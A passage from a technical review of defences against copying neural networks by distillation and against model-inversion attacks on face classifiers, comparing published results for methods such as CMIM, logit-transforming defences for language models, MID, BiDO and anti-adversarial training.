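| TinyImageNet | ResNet-50 → ShuffleNetV2 | 60.61% | 60.58% | 61.36% |
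| ImageNet | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 70.89% | 70.69% | 71.02% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 → MobileNetV2 | 70.93% | 70.86% | 71.25% |

In tests by Ye and colleagues, no copy of a CMIM model beat the baseline, while every rival defence failed in every pairing where they tested it. But the CMIM copies fell short of the baseline by only 0.03 to 0.28 points, and the stingy teacher failed in one pairing by 0.02 points. Many of the results varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs, so whether a defence passes or fails can come down to noise.

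For one pairing and one attack, Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds. The baseline won every time, by 0.09 to 0.27 points. If the two students were equally good, the baseline would win all five about once in 32 tries.

The choice of settings also favoured CMIM. Ye and colleagues tried 13 smoothing strengths for the baseline and report choosing one whose accuracy exceeded that of all the distilled students. They ran most attacks at a single setting, usually a temperature of 4 on the smaller datasets. A real copier would tune the temperature, which is what the maximum over α is meant to counter.

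Copying gave small gains in these tests. The best copy of a model protected by a rival method was made from a nasty teacher, and it beat the baseline by only 1.5 points. CMIM removes the advantage of copying over training on labelled data, but the copies are still good models. The ResNet-18 copied from the CMIM-protected ResNet-50 was 78.64% accurate, close to its teacher's 78.72%.

#### The accuracy of the protected models

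Protected models were slightly more accurate than models trained with cross-entropy alone. In the main results, the gains were 0.09 and 0.91 points for the two CIFAR-100 teachers, 0.60 and 0.79 for the two TinyImageNet teachers, and 0.38 for the ImageNet teacher. The 0.91-point gain, for a ResNet-50, is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives the same model an accuracy of 77.93%, a gain of only 0.12 points. Across ten networks on CIFAR-100, the gains ranged from 0.05 to 1.32 points. The protected ResNet-50 had an expected calibration error of 11.2%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary training and 21.5% for label smoothing.

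#### Attacks outside the tests

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of undistillability. Their penalty covers rescaling the outputs by powers and is measured on training images. A copier could try other changes, such as subtracting the class mean from each output and magnifying what remains, or could send images unlike the training data, for which nothing forces the outputs to collapse.

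No later paper appears to have attacked CMIM models directly. This is weak evidence in their favour, since researchers broke the nasty teacher within a year and a half of its publication, but only after studying how it worked.

#### Copying from labels alone

Some defences aim to make a model's output probabilities harmful to a student trained on them. Ullah and Khojasteh's ADS-C changes each output in a direction that would mislead a small stand-in student, but limits the change so that the top label, and therefore the protected model's accuracy, stays the same. At the strongest setting, students trained on the altered probabilities lost 17.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 29.6 on CIFAR-10.

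A copier can ignore the probabilities and train on the top labels, which gives 47.01% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with or without the defence. That is only 0.33 points less than training on the undefended probabilities gave. Any defence that keeps the top labels correct, including CMIM, allows this.

Owners can make a model's labels less reliable to hinder copying, but their users then get less reliable answers too. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) describes an attack that copies models of networks, such as social or citation networks, using the predicted classes from a limited number of queries. It remained the most effective of the attacks tested when the owner flipped 10% of the predictions.

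### The language-model version

A language model is also a classifier, because at each step it picks the next token from a fixed vocabulary. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the correct next token as the label Y and the text so far as the input X. They use Z for the logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and aim to lower I(X;Z|Y).

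Their defence leaves the model as it is and multiplies its logits by a matrix before release:

Z′ = (E + AB)·Z

E is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and A and B are thin matrices that training adjusts. A full matrix for Llama 3's 128,256 tokens would need about 16 billion entries. With a rank of 32, A and B together need about 8 million, around 0.1% of the model's parameters.

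Training uses a surrogate student, a small model that stands in for the copier's:

1. Run the teacher on a batch of questions with known answers to get the logits Z, and compute Z′.
2. Calculate the gradient g that would update the student if it learned from Z, and the gradient g′ that would update it if it learned from Z′.
3. Adjust A and B to reduce the cross-entropy of Z′ on the correct tokens, plus λ·cos(g, g′).

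The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. B starts at zero, so at first Z′ = Z and the cosine is 1. The cosine barely moved for the first 300 steps, then fell and settled near −0.2, an angle of about 102 degrees. Fang and colleagues use only the gradients of the student's second-to-last layer, which saves computation.

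#### Results

The teachers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the students were smaller models from the same families. The tests covered GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH (harder maths problems). The table gives student accuracy for the standard distillation method, in which students also learn from reference answers:

| Task | Student | Reference answers only | Undefended teacher | Defended teacher |
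|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen 3B | 68.4% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 58.8% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3B | 46.9% | 46.3% | 42.9% |
| MMLU | Qwen 3B | 59.9% | 60.5% | 58.9% |
| MMLU | Qwen 1.5B | 52.6% | 55.3% | 54.0% |
| MMLU | Llama 3B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 38.9% |
| MATH | Qwen 3B | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| MATH | Qwen 1.5B | 31.8% | 33.2% | 29.4% |

The defence lowered student accuracy in every row of the results. The largest drop was 12 points, for Qwen 1.5B on GSM8K with another distillation method. Students lost an average of 4.5 points on GSM8K, but the surrogates used to train the matrix lost 8.8, so some of the effect is specific to the surrogate.

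Some students still gained from the defended teacher. On GSM8K, Qwen 3B did better with the teacher's help than with the reference answers alone under all four distillation methods, so the teacher remained distillable by a standard like the one Ye and colleagues use. On MMLU, even the students trained only on reference answers had learned from model-written text, because Fang and colleagues had large Qwen and Llama models write the worked answers. The teacher itself wrote the answers for the Qwen students.

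Fang and colleagues report that the teachers kept their accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU. On MATH, the Qwen teacher lost 3.4 points, falling from 53.8% to 50.4%, while the students in the table lost 6.8 and 3.8. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that a defence is no better than releasing a worse model if it lowers the teacher's accuracy as much as the student's. By that measure, the defence barely helped against the smaller student, which lost only 0.4 points more than the teacher.

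The copiers in these tests also did not adapt to the defence, because Fang and colleagues tuned the distillation settings on undefended outputs and reused them against it.

#### The λ sweep

On GSM8K, student accuracy generally fell as λ rose, but large values also noticeably reduced the teacher's accuracy. Fang and colleagues chose λ = 1. When they removed the cross-entropy term, which is like making λ infinite, the teacher's accuracy dropped so far that the model was unusable. Raising the rank of A and B, like raising λ, gave more protection but lowered the teacher's accuracy.

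### Does the matrix reduce information?

Fang and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to prove that I(X;Z′|Y) ≤ I(X;Z|Y), and conclude that any such matrix helps to reduce the information in the logits. But the two sides are equal whenever the matrix is invertible, because invertible maps preserve mutual information.

The matrix E + AB starts as the identity and is invertible for almost any choice of A and B. It has an inverse exactly when the 32 × 32 matrix I + BA does. If it has no inverse, it erases at most 32 of the few thousand directions in which a language model's logits can vary.

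Suppose a model gives three tokens logits of 4, 1 and 0. The matrix adds a quarter of the first logit to the second and half of it to the third, so the service releases 4, 2 and 2. A student would learn that the second and third tokens are equally likely. But anyone who knows the matrix can recover the original logits by subtracting 1 from the second and 2 from the third.

A copier usually doesn't know the matrix, so the defence can still make copying harder, but mutual information doesn't measure that difficulty. A copier with some correct answers could try to learn a correction of the same low rank while training the student. Fang and colleagues did not test this.

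The second term in the training loss also doesn't measure information. Fang and colleagues say they can't prove a link between the gradient angle and I(X;Z). If the cosine of that angle is 0, the released logits push the student in an unrelated direction. If it is negative, they push the student partly backwards, and at −1 a copier could recover the original direction by reversing the sign. The loss therefore rewards misleading the student, which is different from giving it less information.

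Whether or not this theory is right, the measured drops in student accuracy are evidence that a trained distortion can hinder standard distillation, but they don't show that lower conditional mutual information was the cause.

### What restricted access leaves to copy

Fang and colleagues' defence matters only if the copier can see a probability for every token, and commercial services rarely allow this. According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), these services typically return the log-probabilities of only the 5 or 20 most likely tokens.

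OpenAI's newest models may not return log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Some GPT-5 models did return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.4 returned them for up to 20 tokens at each step. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, users can switch off reasoning on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the same rule applies to GPT-6, its strongest models give a copier only text.

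#### How much the top probabilities hide

Nie and colleagues calculate what a copier can't know when a service reveals only the K highest logits. Each hidden token could have any logit up to the lowest one revealed, so the hidden tokens together could hold any share of the probability from 0 up to

U = (V−K)·e^τ / (S + (V−K)·e^τ)

V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest revealed logit, and S is the sum of e^z over the revealed logits z. If a model with a 1,000-token vocabulary reveals logits of 10 and 5, the other 998 tokens could hold anything from 0% to 87% of the probability.

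For a small Qwen3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, U averaged 0.91 at K = 20. The uncertainty is much smaller when a service returns log-probabilities, because the copier can then add up the revealed probabilities and subtract the total from 1. In the same model, this remainder averaged 17.6%.

#### Copying skill from text

Hiding most of the distribution does not protect the model's skill. Nie and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on GSM8K until its accuracy rose from 4.0% to 44.6%, then tried to copy this gain into the original model. They repeated the test with programming problems. The table gives the share of the gain that each kind of access recovered:

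| What the copier used | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| top probabilities | 12% | 46% |
| all the probabilities | 56% | 44% |
| the teacher's written solutions | 96% | 100% |

For maths, 2,000 written solutions were enough. The table shows that a copier needs to see the teacher work through problems. It doesn't show that text contains more information than probabilities, because the probabilities in the first two rows covered only the prompts and none of the teacher's solutions. Matching those probabilities closely was not enough. The student with access to all of them closed 99% of the measured gap to the teacher's distribution but recovered only 56% of the skill.

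These results come from one 0.6-billion-parameter model. The student started from the same base model as the teacher, which makes copying easier than it would be for a competitor starting from a different one. But the ranking for maths is clear, and a service that sells written answers can't withhold them.

A penalty on the probabilities therefore protects large commercial language models the least, because their copiers mostly have text. It is more relevant to classifiers that return a score for every class, such as the services that *Caliber* considers. Their owners can also return only the top label, which removes the dark knowledge without retraining, but users then lose the confidence scores.

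#### Defending the text

Other defences change the text itself. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) aims to rewrite a model's reasoning so that the student's accuracy falls by more than a chosen margin δ and the teacher's falls by no more than a small ε. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the answers, for example by having the model briefly discuss an unrelated subject, discard it and then solve the problem. Both papers measure success by the accuracy of student and teacher, and neither method needs an estimate of mutual information.

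## Does lower dependence make models harder to attack?

MID and BiDO both rest on the same reasoning:

1. An inversion attack works by exploiting the dependence between a model and its training data.
2. The penalty lowers that dependence.
3. The attack therefore recovers less.

Most tests of these defences check only whether the attack recovers less. That doesn't show that lower dependence is the reason, because a penalty could weaken the attack in some other way. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Rasmus Torp, Shailen Smith and Adam Breuer of Dartmouth College tested whether dependence is the cause. They conclude that a model is easier to invert the more it relies on patterns that people can see, and that dependence is not what makes it vulnerable.

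Most of the experiments use networks that recognise the 530 people in FaceScrub from high-resolution photographs. The attacker has white-box access and runs the Plug & Play Attack (PPA), the standard generator-based attack in this setting.

### Dependence inside defended networks

Torp and colleagues measured HSIC, the kernel-based dependence measure that BiDO penalises, between the input and the output of each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-152. They used the HSIC code that Peng and colleagues wrote for BiDO. Their comparison method was TL-DMI, which limits how many parameters are trained on the private data.

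| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | HSIC, block 1 | HSIC, block 2 | HSIC, block 3 | HSIC, block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 71.5 | 72.6 | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| BiDO, retuned | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 71.8 |

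BiDO with its usual settings slightly raised HSIC, the quantity it is meant to lower. In a ResNet-18 the rise was large, from 37.8 to 73.8 in the third block, while attack accuracy fell from 90.1% to 53.0%. HSIC may have risen because the settings give the label term ten times the weight of the leakage term (0.5 against 0.05), and a layer that depends strongly on the label also has to depend on the input. TL-DMI had the lowest attack accuracy in the table and left HSIC almost unchanged.

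MID is a partial exception, because it lowered HSIC in the last block from 72.7 to 62.0. In these networks MID adds its noise and applies its penalty after the fourth block, just before the final layer. The table has no measurements there, so it can't show whether the penalty reduced I(X;Z), though its HSIC figures are a fair test of BiDO.

### Lowering the dependence on purpose

The retuned network in the last row is the one whose HSIC fell while its attack accuracy rose. Torp and colleagues trained it with a leakage weight of 0.001 and no label term. Peng and colleagues had found that, without the label term, a weight of 0.1 stopped the network from learning at all, but at 0.001 it learned normally.

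The contrast was sharper in the ResNet-18. Ordinary BiDO had an HSIC of about 73.8 in every block and an attack accuracy of 53.0%, whereas the retuned network had an HSIC below 5 in the first three blocks and an attack accuracy of 81.7%. Part of the difference in attack accuracy comes from test accuracy, which was 88.4% for ordinary BiDO and 94.3% for the retuned network. The attack on the retuned networks also covered only 75 of the 530 people. Still, if the defence worked by lowering HSIC, the retuned network should have resisted the attack much better.

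The retuned network's HSIC rises from 2.2 in the first block to 71.8 in the fourth. By the data-processing inequality, mutual information with the photograph cannot rise from one block to a later one, so if the fourth block still holds a lot of information about the photograph, the first does too, despite its low HSIC. The retraining therefore probably changed how the early blocks arrange their activations without removing much information from them. This is strong evidence against using HSIC as a guide to privacy, but only weak evidence about what a real reduction in mutual information would do.

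### Memorised photographs that the attack can't recover

If dependence on the training data drives inversion, a network that has memorised that data should be very easy to invert. Torp and colleagues tested this by shuffling the names on the training photographs before training. Shuffled names have no connection to faces, so the network can only learn them photograph by photograph. Their ResNet-152 learned 99.6% of them, and its test accuracy was 0.1%.

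PPA failed against this network. Attack accuracy has no clear meaning when each label covers a mixture of people, so the researchers used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, to measure the distance between each reconstruction and the nearest training photograph with the same label. The average distance was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a network trained on the right names. A ResNet-18 gave nearly the same result.

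Suppose the labels on the four photographs of Alice and Bob are shuffled so that one photograph of each person is labelled "Alice" and the other two are labelled "Bob". A network that learns these labels perfectly has I(X;Ŷ) = 1 bit, the same as an accurate network. But its output carries no information about who is in the picture, so the whole bit is information beyond the true name. An attacker who looks for "Alice" is looking for what the photographs with that label have in common, and here they show different people.

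A network can depend heavily on its training data and still resist inversion, but memorisation can make membership inference almost trivial. Someone who already has a photograph and its shuffled label can check whether the network reproduces that label, which it does for 99.6% of training photographs and about one in 530 others.

### Faces reconstructed from hidden pixels

The opposite test is to train a network on almost none of the data. Torp and colleagues chose which pixels to keep as follows:

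1. Put a layer in front of the network that multiplies each pixel by its own adjustable weight.
2. Train with a penalty that pushes these weights towards zero, hardest for the pixels that mattered least in a preliminary run, and drop any pixel whose weight gets small enough.
3. Discard that network, black out the dropped pixels in every training photograph, and train a new network on what is left.

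For the ResNet-152 this removed 97.8% of each photograph, leaving about 1,100 of 50,176 pixels. The new network reached 91.0% test accuracy. PPA's attack accuracy was 59.2% against it and 63.4% against the early-stopped undefended network, which had about the same test accuracy. IF-GMI, a stronger attack that also adjusts the generator's internal features, reached 86.0% against the new network and 88.6% against the early-stopped one. Hiding nearly all the pixels therefore gave almost no protection beyond what came from the loss of test accuracy.

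This result undermines a family of privacy guarantees that limit how precisely an attacker can estimate the training data. They cover only unbiased estimates, which are right on average whatever the data are. The hidden pixels had no effect on the network, so no unbiased estimate of them exists, and the guarantee for them is as strong as it can be. But a real attacker can use biased estimates. The generator already encodes what faces look like, so it can fill in the pixels between those the network saw.

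The experiment is weaker evidence about mutual information, because the remaining pixels can hold far more information than an attacker needs. With three eight-bit colour values each, 1,100 pixels can carry about 26,000 bits, while identifying one of 530 people takes about 9 bits. By Fano's inequality, a classifier that is 91% accurate on 530 equally common people must carry at least 7.8 bits about the name. Deleting pixels removed most of the raw data but left most of the identifying information, so a penalty on I(X;Ŷ) would have measured nearly the same leakage as before.

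### Non-robust features

Torp and colleagues offer a different explanation, from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that these changes work because classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. They called these patterns non-robust features.

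Suppose Alice's photographs are brighter than Bob's by 0.001 in each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is about a quarter of the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. Each pixel also varies at random by about 0.02 from photograph to photograph, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling Alice from Bob. But the sum of all 10,000 pixels differs by 10 on average between the two people, and varies at random by only about 2. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the two averages is right 99.4% of the time.

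The pattern is an excellent predictor but very fragile. Darkening each pixel in Alice's photograph by 0.001 makes the classifier output "Bob". A robust feature, such as the shape of Alice's nose, changes pixels by much more, perhaps 0.2, so erasing it would visibly alter the picture.

Robust and non-robust features both help a classifier, but only robust ones help an inversion attack. If the classifier recognises Alice by her nose, a search for the image it most strongly labels "Alice" moves towards images with her nose. If it recognises her by the faint pattern, the best-scoring image could be any face that happens to produce the pattern.

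#### Predicting attacks from robustness

If this explanation is right, defences that reduce inversion should also make networks more fragile. Torp and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly after an adversary has changed every pixel by up to a fixed amount. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and counted an image as correct only if it survived all four. The next table gives robust accuracy on FaceScrub for changes of up to 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness step.

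| Defence | ResNet-152: attack accuracy | ResNet-152: robust accuracy | ResNet-18: attack accuracy | ResNet-18: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.2% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 78.4% |
| MID | 39.1% | 77.0% | 71.4% | 82.5% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.3% |

The defences rank in the same order on both measures within each network, but BiDO and MID swap places between the ResNet-152 and the ResNet-18.

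To test the relationship more formally, the researchers fitted a regression to 18 networks. These covered FaceScrub and CelebA, both sizes of ResNet, and no defence, MID, BiDO and two versions of TL-DMI:

log-odds of attack accuracy = β₀ + β₁·(test accuracy) + β₂·(robust accuracy at 0.0025) + β₃·(robust accuracy at 0.0005) + β₄·(robust accuracy at 0.00001)

The regression accounted for about 95% of the variation in attack accuracy, with an average error of 4.2 percentage points. Test accuracy alone accounted for about half, and it added almost nothing once robust accuracy was included. Each one-point drop in attack accuracy went with a drop in robust accuracy of 0.31 points at 0.0025, 5.4 points at 0.0005 and 0.91 points at 0.00001. The 5.4-point estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 58.3).

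Five coefficients are a lot to fit to 18 networks, and a correlation can't show the direction of causation. As Torp and colleagues expected, the relationship was also much weaker for defences that disrupt the gradients an attacker follows.

### Anti-adversarial training

A direct test is to make networks rely on non-robust features and see whether attacks get weaker. Torp and colleagues did this with a method that they call anti-adversarial training:

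minimise E[ loss(Y, f(X)) + w · min_δ loss(Y′, f(X+δ)) ]

Y′ is a wrong name drawn at random, δ is a change too small to see, and w is a weight. (They write λ for w, which here does not multiply a leakage term.) For each training photograph, the method runs as follows:

1. Take a photograph of Alice and draw another name, say Bob.
2. Find a tiny change to the photograph that makes the current network lean towards "Bob". In the FaceScrub tests on a ResNet-152, no pixel could change by more than 0.00015.
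3. Train the network to answer "Alice" for the original photograph and "Bob" for the changed one.

The changed photograph still shows Alice's face, so the network can reach the answer "Bob" only by using the faint pattern in the change. Ordinary adversarial training instead teaches the network to keep answering "Alice", and so to ignore such patterns.

The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, randomly assigning five to w = 0.04 and five to w = 0 (ordinary training). PPA's attack accuracy averaged 84% against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against those trained with w = 0.04. In a separate comparison of defences, an anti-adversarially trained network had 93.9% test accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an undefended one. Attack accuracy against the defended network was 5.8% for PPA and 8.4% for IF-GMI. On CelebA, IF-GMI's attack accuracy was still 18.8%, down from 79.3%.

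The defense made this network extremely fragile. Changes of up to 0.00001 per pixel, about a four-hundredth of a brightness step, cut its accuracy on FaceScrub to 11.9%, while an undefended network stayed at 96.0%. Attack accuracy stayed between 4.9% and 9.9% as w ranged from 0.01 to 0.15, so including the extra term mattered more than its exact weight. Training was also unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy in later rounds, so the researchers had to save each network when its accuracy was high.

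Random assignment makes this experiment the strongest causal evidence in the paper. It shows that adding the term makes attacks fail, but not that lower dependence never helps, since attacks can fail for more than one reason. The HSIC measurements also leave out the anti-adversarially trained networks, so they don't show whether dependence fell there too. The experiment shows that an owner can get better protection than MID gave, at nearly the same test accuracy, using a loss without an information penalty.

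Torp and colleagues cite older studies with similar results. Mejia and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made networks easier to invert, and other studies found that robust networks were more exposed to membership inference and model extraction.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

If MID doesn't protect data by lowering dependence, some of its apparent protection may come from attacks that search badly. In a later paper, Smith and the same two colleagues tested this with two modified versions of PPA, which change its loss function and take larger steps. Across 13 kinds of network and two datasets, the best version beat standard PPA in 25 of 26 tests on a ResNet-152. The exception was the anti-adversarially trained network on FaceScrub, where attack accuracy stayed at 5.8%.

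The results for MID and BiDO depended heavily on the dataset. The last column gives the highest attack accuracy among standard PPA and its two modified versions:

| Network and data | Defence | Test accuracy | Standard PPA | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | none | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| | MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| | BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub | none | 94.7% | 89.0% | 97.8% |
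| | MID | 94.9% | 59.5% | 85.0% |
| | BiDO | 92.1% | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | none | 84.5% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| | MID | 80.2% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| | BiDO | 74.7% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| DenseNet-169, CelebA | none | 85.6% | 50.3% | 67.4% |
| | MID | 73.0% | 41.9% | 64.8% |
| | BiDO | 61.1% | 13.2% | 16.1% |

MID's best result is on the ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, where it lowered the strongest attack's accuracy by 38 points compared with the undefended network, with no loss of test accuracy. On the DenseNet-169, it lowered attack accuracy by 13 points under the strongest attack and about 30 under the standard one. MID therefore protects people in FaceScrub, though less than tests with the standard attack suggested.

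On CelebA, MID gave no useful protection to either network. The ResNet-152 was easier to attack with MID than without it. For the DenseNet-169, MID reduced attack accuracy by less than 3 points and test accuracy by almost 13. BiDO's lowest attack accuracy, 16.1%, came from a network that identified only 61.1% of test photographs correctly, so much of that protection probably comes from the network being less accurate.

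The changes to PPA don't work for every attack. When Smith and colleagues applied them to IF-GMI, its attack accuracy rose against only three of the 13 FaceScrub networks. Against MID, it fell from 38.0% with the usual settings to below 30% with the new ones. An attacker therefore has to try several methods, and so does an owner who wants to know how much a model exposes.

The stronger attacks also weaken part of the evidence from the earlier paper. Its regression used standard PPA, which reconstructed few faces from TL-DMI networks. The new attacks raised accuracy against TL-DMI on FaceScrub from 15.1% to 45.9%, so some of the apparent privacy in the regression was a failure of the attack.

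### Does a reconstruction look like the person?

Attack accuracy depends on the classifier that scores the attack's images as well as on the attack. This classifier is usually Inception-v3, trained on the same people as the model under attack. It may recognise Alice partly by non-robust features, so it could accept a face that doesn't look like her or reject a good likeness that lacks those features.

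Smith and colleagues trained a second Inception-v3 to resist adversarial changes and used it to score the same reconstructions. Under standard PPA on FaceScrub, reconstructions from the undefended ResNet-152 scored 46.3%, compared with 82.3% with the usual evaluation model, while those from an adversarially trained network scored 90.1%, compared with 43.0%. The usual model therefore understates how much robust networks reveal.

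Changing the evaluation classifier makes little difference to the conclusion about MID. On FaceScrub, MID cut attack accuracy to a little under half its undefended level with either classifier, from 82.3% to 39.1% with one and from 46.3% to 21.9% with the other. With the strongest attacks and the new classifier, attack accuracy on FaceScrub was 36.4% with MID and 76.4% with no defence, but on CelebA it was 70.2% with MID and 66.2% with no defence.

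#### The critique from 2025

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that the classifier usually used to judge inversion attacks makes them look far more successful than they are. An attack searches for an image that the target model labels "Alice", which is also how one would make an image to fool that model. The judging classifier is trained on the same data for the same task as the target, and images that fool one such classifier often fool others.

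They tested this on reconstructions that did not look like the target. Inception-v3 still gave the target's name to 89% of them. As a control, they paired ordinary photographs of strangers with random names from the dataset, and Inception-v3 gave the paired name less than 1% of the time. The reconstructions therefore contain something that classifiers respond to but people don't see.

As a replacement, Ho and colleagues use Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. They give it a reconstruction and four real photographs of the target and ask whether the reconstruction shows the same person. In a test on pairs of real photographs, it classified 94% of matching pairs and 4% of non-matching pairs as the same person. For PPA's reconstructions from a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, attack accuracy was 30% under Gemini and 87% under Inception-v3. Attack accuracy under Gemini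 was below 80% in all 27 of their test setups.

The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison. A network called MaxViT looked about 12 points harder to attack than a ResNet-18 when Inception-v3 was the judge, but about 2 points easier when Gemini was. A lead of a few points for one defence over another may therefore depend on the judge. The 27 setups included four defences but not MID or BiDO, so they don't show how much of MID's advantage would remain under a different judge.

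Ho and Koh also helped to design TL-DMI and RoLSS, two of the defences that the Dartmouth researchers tested. Their paper came out before both Dartmouth studies. Both groups think that standard attack accuracy mixes recognisable faces with patterns that only classifiers respond to, but they differ on the size and direction of the error. For ordinary networks, Ho and colleagues find that using the standard classifier to judge attacks overstates their success, while Smith and colleagues find that the usual attack is too weak, and both findings can be true.

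### How far the robustness relationship extends

Smith and colleagues returned to the link between inversion and robustness with stronger attacks and two judges. They fitted the same regression to 16 networks that had no defence or used MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, then used it to predict attack accuracy for 32 others. These included gradient-disrupting defences and adversarially trained networks, which the original theory had left out. The regression accounted for 60% of the variation among the 32 with the standard attack and judge, and 74% with the strongest attacks and the robust judge, where the typical error was 16 points.

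Robustness therefore predicts how exposed a network is, even for defences not used to fit the regression. But an error of 16 points is too large for an owner to use robustness in place of an attack. The individual coefficients also changed between the two papers. In the first, test accuracy had a coefficient near zero and robust accuracy at 0.00001 had a clearly positive one. In the second, which used the same attack and judge but a DenseNet-169 instead of the ResNet-18, test accuracy had a large positive coefficient and robust accuracy at 0.00001 had a negative one. Robustness and inversion were still linked overall after this change, but the claim that test accuracy doesn't matter no longer held.

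Smith and colleagues also suggest why the link exists. An attack that uses a face generator can move only in directions that the generator can draw, such as a wider nose or darker eyes. The gradients of a robust network tend to point in such directions, and when the researchers plotted the gradients of adversarially trained networks, the plots outlined the eyes, nose and mouth. Such plots can't replace testing with an attack, though. The gradients of Trap-MID, a defence that plants decoy patterns in the network, looked much less like a face, yet the stronger attacks raised attack accuracy from 40.1% to 87.3%.

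### Settings that the tests leave out

Both Dartmouth studies cover white-box attacks on image classifiers, nearly all trained on faces. The experiments with shuffled names or hidden pixels don't contradict the limit on reconstruction in split deployment, where the attacker wants one particular photograph. Torp and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. They expect guarantees for unbiased estimates to work better against attacks that try to copy individual records exactly, and they leave attacks on shared training updates for later work.

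Neither study tried a larger weight for MID or tested the penalties on I(X;Ŷ|Y). Stealthy Shield Defense isn't meant to stop white-box attackers, so a white-box test would not show how well it works for its main use. Penalties applied by retraining the model are better suited to such a test. The penalty Yang, Hamidi and colleagues used made networks more resistant to adversarial changes. If robust networks are easier to invert, as the Dartmouth results suggest, this kind of training could lower the measured leakage while making faces in the training data easier to reconstruct.
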